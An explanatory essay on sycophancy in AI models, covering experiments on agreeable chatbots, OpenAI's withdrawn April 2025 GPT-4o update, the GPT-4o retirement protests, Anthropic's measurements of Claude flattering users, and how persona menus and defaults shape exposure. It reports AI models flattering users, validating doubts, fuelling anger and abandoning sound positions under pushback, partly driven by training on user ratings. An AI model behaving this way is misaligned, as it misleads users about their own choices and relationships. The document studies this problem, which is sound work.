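### British trials that found no effect on beliefs

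Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report a larger null result in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They asked people in Britain to research climate change, immigration, criminal justice or COVID‑19 policy, and measured their agreement with eight true and eight false statements before and after. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones about equally whether people used a chatbot or a search engine.

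Another 1,711 people used GPT‑4o with either standard instructions or instructions to be persuasive or sycophantic. The sycophantic version was told to support whatever the person already believed. People who used it improved at telling true statements from false ones about as much as those who used the standard version. The estimated difference was 0.03 (plausible range −0.06 to 0.12). In the first trial, research itself had an effect of 0.26 on the same scale, so this trial rules out a large effect of the instructions. A small effect remains possible, because the range includes differences larger than 0.05, the most that Luettgau and colleagues had defined as negligible.

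The measure may also have missed the kind of change that sycophancy would cause. Suppose one person rates a true statement 5 out of 7 and another rates it 3. A sycophantic assistant encourages both, and they move to 6 and 2, which leaves them further apart but keeps their average at 4. Luettgau and colleagues measured extremism separately, but they counted only people who crossed from one side of the scale to the other, so they would have missed someone who went from 5 to 6.

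The British result and Rathje and colleagues' result can therefore both be right. Sycophancy could leave the public just as well informed on average while making individuals surer of what they already thought. The tasks may also matter, because the British participants were looking up facts, which gives an assistant less room to flatter than a discussion of gun control does.

Other experiments have also found little change in opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Sun and Wang's participants left the conversation with much the same attitudes to self-driving cars. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, even flattering advice did not push people with opposite leanings further apart. Naveed and Fain's participants revised their opinions about equally often whichever persona they had.

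Some evidence suggests that ordinary assistants make it harder for people to find out they are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that an assistant will probably give an affirming answer whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. In its experiment, people trying to discover something with a standard chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their ideas. A confirming assistant does no harm to people who already hold the right view, but it hinders those who start with a wrong guess and need a reason to drop it.

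### What assignment leaves out

Random assignment shows an average effect, but people who would choose an agreeable persona might react to it more or less strongly than the average participant.

Agreement may affect people who choose an agreeable persona more than people who are assigned one. In the laboratory studies, people look for agreement when they lack confidence or feel bad, and someone in that state may hold on tightly to the reassurance they get. But the effect could also be smaller, because people who choose an agreeable persona may already be so sure they are right that agreement adds little, or may be used to compliments from assistants and discount them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, frequent AI users converged more after taking advice.

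Cheng and colleagues tested whether personality, age, attitudes to AI and other traits changed the effects of agreement, and found none that reliably did. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same for agreeableness, social ties and trust in AI advice. These results make it somewhat less likely that the effects differ greatly between people, but neither team tested whether the effects depended on which assistant people would have chosen.

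People in these experiments also didn't know what kind of assistant they had. Someone who has set ChatGPT to Friendly knows they asked for warmth and might take its compliments less seriously, or they might forget the setting within a week. Telling people that advice came from an AI did not help them in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but that is different from telling them that the AI is built to take their side.

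Observing people who choose for themselves would not solve the problem. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot use assigned to people had no significant effect. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or they may have used it more because they were already lonely.

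### Letting some people choose and assigning the rest

To measure how an agreeable assistant affects the people who would choose one, an experiment could randomly assign participants to three groups. One group gets an agreeable assistant, one gets a candid assistant, and the third chooses between the two. All participants then discuss a quarrel of their own with the assistant and rate how much they were in the right.

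In an invented example, the averages are 5.2 out of 7 in the agreeable group, 4.2 in the candid group and 4.5 in the group that chose its own assistant, where 55 per cent picked the agreeable one. An ordinary experiment would have only the first two groups and would show an effect of 1.0 point.

The third group makes it possible to split that effect. Because the groups are random, about 55 per cent of the people in the candid group would also have picked the agreeable assistant if they had been able to. The other 45 per cent would have picked the candid one, so they have the same assistant in both groups. Any difference between the two groups must therefore come from the 55 per cent:

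effect on people who would choose agreement = (4.5 − 4.2) / 0.55 ≈ 0.5

The same reasoning, applied to the agreeable group, gives the effect on everyone else:

effect on people who would choose candour = (5.2 − 4.5) / 0.45 ≈ 1.6

In this example, agreement would mostly affect people who would not have chosen it. The ordinary experiment's 1.0 would be the right figure for a company that gave everybody the agreeable assistant, but it would be about twice the effect on people who picked that assistant from a menu. If the group that chose had averaged 5.0 instead, the ordinary experiment would understate the effect on people who picked the agreeable assistant, which would be about 1.5, compared with about 0.4 for everyone else.

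The calculation assumes that an assistant has the same effect on people whether or not they chose it. Researchers could test this by asking everyone which assistant they prefer, then letting some people choose and assigning the rest at random. They could then compare people who chose the agreeable assistant with people who preferred it and were assigned it. Wittenberg and colleagues' news experiment had a similar structure, with channels in place of assistants.

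Conlon and Schwardmann came close to this because they asked people which tasks they wanted AI advice on, then followed the answers in only a small share of cases and decided the rest at random. But participants could only choose when to use an AI and couldn't ask for a more candid one.

The full experiment would have to be large. With 400 people in each group, and ratings that vary as much as they did among Cheng and colleagues' participants, the estimate of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.4. Halving that margin would require about 1,600 people per group.

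The researchers would also have to decide whether to offer the choice before or after people recall the quarrel, since anger may change who picks the agreeable assistant.

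## What deployed assistants and their users show

The experimenters gave every participant an assistant or made them choose one, but ChatGPT users can ignore the persona menu. According to OpenAI, users who want to change persona on the web must open their profile, select Personalization and use the "Base style and tone" dropdown.

### How many people change the persona

Nobody appears to have published how many users select a persona, which ones they pick or how long they keep them. The only usage figure for a single persona comes from OpenAI, which reported in its goblin investigation that Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses. Only people who had selected Nerdy got it, so at least 2.5 per cent of responses went to users who had changed the setting. If Nerdy users were as active as everybody else, they numbered about 20 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users. There were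 probably fewer, because people who explore the settings are likely to use ChatGPT more than most.

An upper limit is harder to give. The menu had seven alternatives to Default, and if all seven had been as popular as Nerdy, they would have accounted for 17.5 per cent of responses. Friendly and Candid may have been more popular than Nerdy because they sound more broadly useful, but people may also have picked Nerdy because it was the funny one. The earlier illustrative calculation assumed that one user in ten changes the setting. That is consistent with the Nerdy figure, but so are one in twenty and one in five.

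Even a full count of Friendly users would not distinguish people who tried it for an afternoon from people who have kept it for a year. OpenAI's regular usage statistics include a category for messages in which people express views or feelings without asking for anything. Breaking that category down by persona would show whether people who choose Friendly talk about personal matters more than people who choose Candid. Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers studying sycophancy, said in LaMontagne's article that developers are not very transparent about how they adjust sycophancy.

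Without such data, the closest real case is GPT‑4o, an agreeable model that OpenAI removed, brought back and finally retired.

### The update that testers preferred

GPT‑4o came out in May 2024. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates from OpenAI's records that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI updated it several times in that period, and the April 2025 update became notorious for flattery.

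OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company produced a sycophantic model update. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

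Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. These users seemed to like it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports, citing four employees, that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the model because users had responded well.

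OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April. By that Sunday it had decided to change the system prompt, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. Nolan (2025) reported at the time, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, that users had complained about the model's enthusiasm. OpenAI's own account describes more serious behaviour, in which the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

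This is rare evidence of what people prefer in a real product. It seems to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, who found no extra demand when an ordinary assistant became more flattering, but the new version also differed in its memory and had more recent data, so testers may have liked it for those reasons instead. The complaints don't show that most users disliked it either. If nine in ten users were slightly pleased and one was appalled, the average rating would look good and many people would still complain. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle this.

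In its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. So the persona menu began partly as a remedy for excessive flattery, though it could also help people get flattery.

### The protest when GPT‑4o disappeared

When OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, it removed GPT‑4o for most users. Users protested within hours, and the company reversed the decision within a day after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Heath (2025), in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was surprised by the "level of attachment" to the old model. The chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a warmer GPT‑5 that would be less annoying "to most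 users" than GPT‑4o had been.

The model the protesters missed was probably more agreeable than its replacement, since OpenAI reported that GPT‑5 had cut sycophantic replies by more than half. They were not, however, asking for the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT‑4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Six per cent did both, so roughly a third of the posts did at least one. Some users objected to GPT‑5's manner, including one who didn't care if it was smarter, because "A lot of smart people are assholes." Others missed GPT‑4o's creativity, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

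Many were also angry that OpenAI had taken away a choice. Lai found that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights and consent, though this is only a correlation. Someone can object to losing an option they seldom used, so this anger is weak evidence of how many people wanted GPT‑4o, let alone how many wanted it for its agreeableness.

The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four posts each. Wu's larger collection has 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, which shows that the protest lasted but not how many people took part. Both collections cover only people who used the protest's hashtag, so neither can show what typical users wanted.

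### One user in a thousand

Usage figures are a better guide to typical demand than protests. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Of 800 million users, 0.1 per cent is 800,000 people, which is enough for a loud protest despite being a small share of users.

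The daily figure of 0.1 per cent of users understates how many people wanted GPT‑4o. OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying users, so most people could not choose it. If one user in 20 had access (an invented figure), 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. And if everybody who used GPT‑4o turned to it only once a week, say after a bad day, the weekly share would be seven times the daily one.

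GPT‑4o had also become less dependable in the conversations where people valued it most. Wu reports that in September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Some people may have stopped choosing GPT‑4o because they could no longer be sure of getting it.

Even after generous allowances for all this, only a small minority of users went out of their way to keep GPT‑4o. Most stayed with the newer model or moved to it, but that doesn't prove they preferred it, because staying took no effort.

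OpenAI says that feedback from the minority of users who missed GPT‑4o directly shaped its next two models. In its retirement notice for GPT‑4o, it also suggested that they try the Friendly persona and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Some of Friendly's users are therefore probably looking for a replacement for GPT‑4o. They would be a good group to study because they have shown that they care how an assistant treats them, but nobody has published data on whether they followed OpenAI's suggestion.

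### Getting agreement without a menu

Users can also get an agreeable answer without choosing Friendly or GPT‑4o, by arguing with the first answer until the assistant gives in. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the best source on how often this happens in real use.

Anthropic took a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then identified 37,657 conversations, about 6 per cent, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. News made up a much smaller share of Americans' web browsing, although a conversation and a website visit are not equivalent.

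Claude itself did the grading. An automated grader looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as far as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38 per cent for spirituality and 25 per cent for relationships. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic ones:

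0.12 × 25 / 9 ≈ 0.33

Claude's common failings included agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The user with the silent friend would be asking about one of the subjects on which Claude was most likely to flatter them.

The 9 per cent looks surprisingly low compared with the approval rates Cheng and colleagues found. Newer models may be better, but Cheng and colleagues also counted all approval of users' actions, whereas Anthropic's grader counted only what it judged excessive. The grader, itself a Claude model, may also tend to miss excesses typical of Claude. Anthropic checked a small subset of the grading by hand, but only on conversations users had shared as feedback.

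Users pushed back in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent for other topics. Across the guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of those with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. Anthropic suggests that pushback helps explain the high rate for relationships. But the published figures imply that its frequency explains very little. If pushback had the same effect on every topic and nothing else mattered, the rates would be:

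relationships: 0.21 × 18 + 0.79 × 9 ≈ 10.9 per cent

other topics: 0.15 × 18 + 0.85 × 9 ≈ 10.4 per cent

The rate for relationships was 25 per cent, higher than the 18 per cent expected even if every user had pushed back. Either pushback is much more likely to make Claude agree in conversations about relationships, or something else about those conversations makes it agree more often. The most likely other cause, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude gets only one side of the story.

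Some of the gap between 18 and 9 per cent may come from how Anthropic defined sycophancy. One of the grader's criteria was keeping to a position when challenged, which Claude can fail only if somebody challenges it. Users who push back may also be correcting a misunderstanding rather than seeking agreement. Still, the pattern fits Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, in which nearly all the sycophantic failures came after the first reply.

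In 79 per cent of relationship conversations, the user never pushed back. When users did push back, on any topic, Claude usually avoided sycophancy. But arguing is more targeted than choosing a persona because it affects only the answer the user dislikes, and it would not appear in a count of the personas users select.

Anthropic used what it had learned to write artificial conversations about relationships and train newer models on them. It then tested those models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, having each one continue as if it had written the earlier replies. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. One user had asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described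 anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changes between models. If the improvement holds in ordinary use, a developer can reduce flattery for everyone, including people who would not choose a candid persona.

### What users say about flattery

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. It estimates that 9.5 per cent of the discussion was negative about sycophancy or similar behaviour, 10.0 per cent was positive about it, and 8.0 per cent was about prompts to reduce it.

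These percentages are rough. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts with 73 words related to sycophancy, then counted feelings and themes using word lists, which can misclassify sarcasm. Regular posters in a forum about ChatGPT are also unlikely to be typical users. Still, praise and complaint were almost equally common, which suggests that not everybody hates flattery.

Some users who dislike how assistants respond have found workarounds. One asks neutral questions. This user found that mentioning feeling unwell and asking whether bananas are an allergen gets a much more alarming answer than asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. Another found that beginning an instruction with "Be" instead of "You are" made ChatGPT sound more like a machine. Others just skip the compliments when they read a response.

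One Reddit user with a startup sought criticism from ChatGPT, although the laboratory studies suggested that a business founder would prefer encouragement. This person relied on ChatGPT for the startup, suspected that its responses were always approving, and tested it with deliberately weak ideas, which also received approval. The same user reports setting ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, and praises Grok for calling an offensive joke rude. Another user, who had not thought to test ChatGPT, believed in a project because of its praise, then lost all motivation on realising how little the praise meant. Both users came to resent the flattery.

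People who value affirmation often describe having little of it elsewhere. Noshin and colleagues found this pattern among users dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, some of whom credited ChatGPT with helping them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. A user who worked in mental health defended GPT‑4o for acknowledging how hard it had been for somebody to seek help. Whether that is sycophancy depends on whether the praise was warranted, and it may well be for someone who has just asked for help after years of depression. Other users worried that the same people were the most likely to become dependent.

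Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. Access to supportive friends or affordable professionals affected whether people turned to a chatbot, and some had mixed feelings about using one but saw few alternatives. But the LGBTQ+ participants were less likely to have used a chatbot in the situations described, by about 8.5 percentage points on average, and sycophancy was among their reasons for avoiding it. That difference is uncertain because the comparison group had only 13 people. Still, the survey gives some reason not to assume that people who need more support will want more flattery.

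Loneliness also makes harm harder to judge. An agreeable assistant may replace better advice for somebody with a sensible friend to ask, but a person who has nobody might otherwise get no advice at all. In Anthropic's study, 22 per cent of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, but the transcripts can't show whom the others would have asked.

### Why people ask for truth and choose agreement

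Truthfulness came first in Coelho and Hale's survey of what people expect of AI. Yet more than half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study picked the sycophantic assistant, and OpenAI's testers preferred an update that the company later had to withdraw.

Some of this may not be a contradiction. A value can be the one people name most often without a majority naming it, so the survey and the choices could reflect different people. The same person can also want accurate facts in general but an ally in a quarrel.

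People may think they are getting the truth, which would be more worrying. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased, and the founder on Reddit discovered the problem only by giving ChatGPT bad ideas. Someone who is wrong about a quarrel but is told they are right has no obvious reason to think they chose comfort over honesty.

Some users recognize flattery and still enjoy it. Caddy (2026), *"I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits"*, takes its title from one such user. A warning label would do little for this person, who already knows the assistant is flattering them.

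Timing probably matters as well. Users give a thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, but the harm from a bad answer may appear weeks later, when a project fails or a friend stops calling. By then, users are unlikely to go back and change the rating. Simo distinguishes between what people say they want in the moment and what they want from AI over time, and OpenAI said after the April withdrawal that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But a user who lost a friend because ChatGPT defended an unfair message may blame the friend and remain satisfied with ChatGPT, so measuring long-term satisfaction could also miss the problem.

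## Defaults and menu design

If most people never open the persona menu, the company's choice of default matters more than users' choices. Studies of pensions, organ donation and software show how often people keep the default, and these findings help in judging which menu designs would limit flattery.

### How strongly defaults hold

The best-known evidence is Madrian and Shea's (2001) study of an American company pension plan. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 86 per cent of new employees joined the plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50 per cent when they had to sign up.

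The same paper describes an organ donation experiment in which 82 per cent of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, and 42 per cent did when not donating was the default. Among those who had to choose without a default, 79 per cent agreed to donate, so only the default of not donating led to a very different result.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by d = 0.68 on average, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no decisions. The results varied widely. Defaults had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 datasets, had no significant effect in 10, and made people less likely to choose the default option in 2.

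People might keep a default because they take it as a recommendation, because it feels like something they already have, or because switching takes effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly the design of each study they reviewed invited each reaction. Defaults worked better when they resembled a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but this evidence is weak because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Defaults also had larger effects on consumer choices, which are probably the closest match for choosing a persona.

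A default can decide what people start with and still change little in the long run. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed pension savers for longer and found that many changed jobs and withdrew their money, and that automatic enrolment ultimately raised saving by only 0.6 per cent of income. Similarly, a company could make a candid persona the default and find that few users apologise to their friends.

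The published averages may also be too high. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, and got an average d of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected that average for journals' preference for positive results and got 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, their correction lowered the average from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of zero to 0.43, so they called the evidence undecided. Jachimowicz and colleagues had found no such bias in the studies they collected. One of their tests even suggested that studies with large effects were missing, though they warned that such tests are less reliable when results vary so much.

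Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the corrected average is misleading. The correction assumes that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve, so an average near zero implies that almost as many nudges backfire as work. Yet 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive. The data fit both the explanation that researchers left many failures unpublished and the explanation that most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones. Maier and colleagues' own method implies an average effect of 0.26 among nudges that work as intended.

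Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to averaging such different nudges, and Maier and colleagues agree that some of them may work. An average that includes cafeteria portions and pension plans is a poor guide to a persona menu, and evidence from software is more relevant.

### Settings in software

In the early days of personal computers, Jared Spool's team asked Microsoft Word users to email in their settings files, and several hundred did. *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) reports that fewer than 5 per cent had changed any of the more than 150 settings. Autosave was off by default, so almost everyone was working without it. A programmer had filled the settings file with zeroes as a placeholder, and nobody had ever supplied the real defaults. The users the team interviewed, however, said that Microsoft must have had its reasons.

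The study was informal, and people change a setting more often when they care about it. In 2017, after a long public argument about how much data Windows 10 collected, Microsoft said that about 70 per cent of users had kept the default, which was the fuller level of collection. The Register's *70% of Windows 10 users are totally happy* (2017) points out that the other 30 per cent had found the setting and changed it.

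*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,354 Americans, nearly all of whom used Google. When the researchers required one group to choose a search engine, only 1.2 per cent of its Google users moved to Bing. The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81 per cent accepted. They were free to switch back afterwards, but 46 per cent of them were still using Bing two months later. Of those who stayed, 38 per cent said they preferred Bing, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

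Allcott and colleagues estimate that the effort of switching hardly matters, but that about a third of users pay no attention to the setting. If the same is true of personas, moving ChatGPT's menu to a more convenient place would have little effect. However, many people were almost indifferent between the two search engines, and a $1 payment was enough to raise Bing's share to 31 per cent. People may be quicker to notice and change an assistant whose manner they dislike.

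AI companies have published little about their own settings. In August 2025, GPT‑5 replaced ChatGPT's manual choice of models with an automatic one. Sam Altman reported that the share of users using reasoning models each day rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). These models work through a problem before answering. The new model's appeal may explain some of the rise, but the figures suggest that many people who benefit from an option never pick it from a menu.

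A default may also influence people who have changed it. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked models with sarcastic and cold personas over 100-turn conversations. The models drifted back towards their default manner, especially on high-stakes subjects. If commercial presets behave the same way, an assistant set to Candid could gradually return to its default manner during a long conversation about a divorce. Simo acknowledged that personalities had drifted in earlier versions of ChatGPT, and said that GPT‑5.1 follows custom instructions more reliably.

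### A hypothetical menu under two defaults

Suppose that 10 per cent of users open the persona menu, and that 55 per cent of those choose an agreeable persona, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment. If the default is neutral, the only people with an agreeable persona are those who picked it:

0.10 × 0.55 = 5.5 per cent of all users

If the default is agreeable, the 90 per cent who never open the menu have one too:

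0.90 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 95.5 per cent of all users

The 10 per cent is a guess, so the table shows other values. Five per cent is roughly Spool's figure for Word, and 30 per cent is the figure for Windows.

| Users who open the menu | Agreeable persona, neutral default | Agreeable persona, agreeable default |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 16.5% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 77.5% |
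| 100% | 55% | 55% |

The gap between the two defaults always equals the share of users who leave the menu alone, whatever the other users prefer. If only 30 per cent of those who open the menu wanted agreement, the figures in the 10 per cent row would be 3 and 93, still 90 points apart.

The calculation assumes that the same share of users open the menu under either default. More would probably open it if the default were unpopular. But even if the share tripled to 30 per cent under a candid default, 16.5 per cent of users would end up with an agreeable persona, far fewer than under an agreeable default.

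In the last row, the company makes everybody choose. This would produce ten times as many agreeable assistants as a neutral default that 90 per cent of users keep, even though it sounds like the most respectful design. Real defaults fall somewhere between the two columns, since every ordinary model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards the user's side.

### Changing the default or changing the options

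A candid or neutral default would reach the people who never open the menu, and there is fairly good evidence that most of them would keep it. The main drawback is that some would like the assistant less, as Naveed and Fain's participants did, and might move to a competitor. In Allcott and colleagues' model, making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would keep using a search engine they liked less.

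A candid default can also be warm. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) observes that companies typically offer one friendly, helpful persona although many others are possible. A firm and warm default, like the prompt Pulipaka and colleagues tested, would probably lose fewer users than a blunt one. It would also have to be fair, because wrongly blaming people is no better than wrongly clearing them.

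A company could instead vary only the tone of the personas. Friendly could be warmer than Efficient, but both would have to correct the same errors and raise the same serious objections. It would then matter much less which persona people picked, or whether they picked one at all. Tests suggest that this is partly achievable, since models can be warm without agreeing more when their instructions ask for both.

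Keeping the standard fixed is difficult in practice. The company would have to audit every preset again for each new model and decide what a short answer may leave out. If an Efficient answer has room for one objection and a Friendly answer has room for four, the two presets can meet the same standard only if the Efficient answer includes the most important objection.

### Settings that expire, labels and trials

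Some flattery may come from personas that people have forgotten they chose. A persona could last for one conversation, or ChatGPT could ask after a month whether to keep it. Such a reminder might have helped the people who forgot to switch back from Bing. But when a persona expires, the user returns to the default, so expiry reduces flattery only if the default is more candid. Expiry would also annoy people who were happy with their choice.

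If people could limit a persona to one kind of task, many would probably choose Candid for work and Friendly for relationships, since the participants in Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' small study wanted different personalities for different tasks. They would then lose the candour about their friends that they would get from using Candid for everything. Anthropic found that Claude was especially likely to flatter people when discussing relationships.

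Labels are easier to change. "Warm and chatty" describes how Friendly sounds, but if tests showed that the persona raises fewer objections to users' plans, its label could include that too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether disclosing an assistant's style, prompting users to reflect or warning them about the consequences would change what they choose. A clear label could also attract people to flattery. In He and colleagues' experiment, a list of partisan sources helped participants find the bot they agreed with.

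Knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave participants the same recommendation and evidence, but personalised some conversations to the participant's context. In those conversations, 59.2 per cent of people reconsidered their decision, compared with 35.0 per cent in the others. Participants noticed the personalisation and said it had influenced them. Reconsidering may have been sensible, so this isn't evidence of harm. But their ratings of the AI did not detectably change, so a company that checked only user satisfaction would have missed the effect.

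People could also try the personas before choosing, without knowing which was which. Allcott and colleagues found that a trial can change what people choose. They offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose between the two. Fifty-eight per cent accepted, and a third of those kept Bing, or about 19 per cent of everyone offered the money. Without a trial, only 1.2 per cent chose Bing. Two-thirds of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected.

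However, a short trial of personas could favour flattering ones, as it did in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment. Users can feel understood after a few turns, before they can tell whether the advice was good.

More users might choose a candid persona if they tried it for longer first. For browsers, Allcott and colleagues consider making Bing the default at first and showing a choice screen only later. In their model, this would cut Google's share by 15 percentage points and leave users about as well off as before. An assistant could similarly start everybody on a candid persona and offer the menu after a few weeks. Nobody appears to have tested this. People who wanted comfort in those weeks would have to do without it, and a few weeks might still be too short for the results of bad advice about a friendship to show.

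### Better models or open choice

Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that menus alone can do much about sycophancy, since most people in their choice experiment picked the sycophantic assistant and users can also push an assistant to agree with them. They conclude that preventing the harm will depend mainly on changing the models. Menus also can't protect people who never open them, as the worked example illustrates.

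The political scientist Andrew Hall is more hopeful about menus. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he describes a labelled viewpoint as "a tool you pick up, not a filter you can’t see". He argues that the likely alternative to a menu is an assistant that guesses what each user wants to hear. People who ask about politics may be angry, undecided or just testing the assistant, so a model that tries to infer their wishes will tend to drift towards agreement, and users may never notice.

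Hall built a prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then offers the same question from a choice of political viewpoints. The essay also sketches three designs for commercial assistants and is frank about their drawbacks:

- The assistant could answer and then invite the user to see a partisan analysis, but people might seldom accept.
- It could show answers from different viewpoints side by side, but readers might find this tiresome, and somebody has to decide which viewpoints to include.
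- It could ask users to pick a viewpoint in advance, but most conversations aren't political, people could forget what they had picked, and they might end up in echo chambers.

The last design most resembles a persona menu. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes AI models, and from the investment firm a16z crypto.

The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Ibrahim and colleagues compare a menu with a less sycophantic model, whereas Hall compares it with hidden personalisation. A company could both reduce flattery in the model and tell users about any slant that remains. Eder and colleagues likewise call for users to know about personalisation and consent to it.

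Hall's argument is also stronger for politics than for personal conduct. Several views on abortion have thoughtful defenders, and a person can reasonably ask to hear the best case for one of them. No comparable school of thought holds that the user is always right about their friends. But Hall's idea of giving the neutral answer first could still apply to personal conduct. If the user asks about the angry message, the assistant could first say that it was unfair, then offer to talk about how much the cancelled dinner hurt.

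### What the published rules say

American federal guidance treats a slant that users ask for differently from one that a company builds in. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, sets out two principles for language models: they must be truthful when users want factual information, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

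A clearly labelled conservative or progressive persona would seem to fit this exception better than a hidden adjustment to the user's politics. The principle on truthfulness has no such exception, so a user could ask for a partisan reading of crime statistics but not for false statistics. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, the memorandum covers public procurement, took effect in March 2026 and is due to lapse in December 2027. It therefore doesn't govern what ChatGPT offers the public. Neither principle deals with flattery about a user's own behaviour.

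The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, mentions flattery. The Decoder reports that the 63-page February 2025 version gives customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom as its main principles. Moore (2026), in *Enterprise Sycophancy*, quotes the Model Spec's statement that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)". It may instead politely push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Because the wording is "may", an assistant that seldom pushed back would still comply.

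The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also promises users transparency about the important rules behind ChatGPT's behaviour, including when OpenAI significantly adapts that behaviour through system messages. Presets work through system messages too. If the Friendly preset made ChatGPT noticeably less critical, the promise would seem to require OpenAI to tell users, and describing the preset as "warm and chatty" does not do that.

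### Whether adults should be free to choose comfort

One objection to all of these designs is that adults can decide for themselves what they want to hear. One reader of Simo's essay, who had turned to ChatGPT while recovering from psychological abuse, hoped that OpenAI would favour autonomy over paternalism. This reader wrote that having an assistant available at three in the morning brings some relief and leaves more patience for other people. Another reader complained that pushback from a model "can just become paternalism" when they are trying to get something done.

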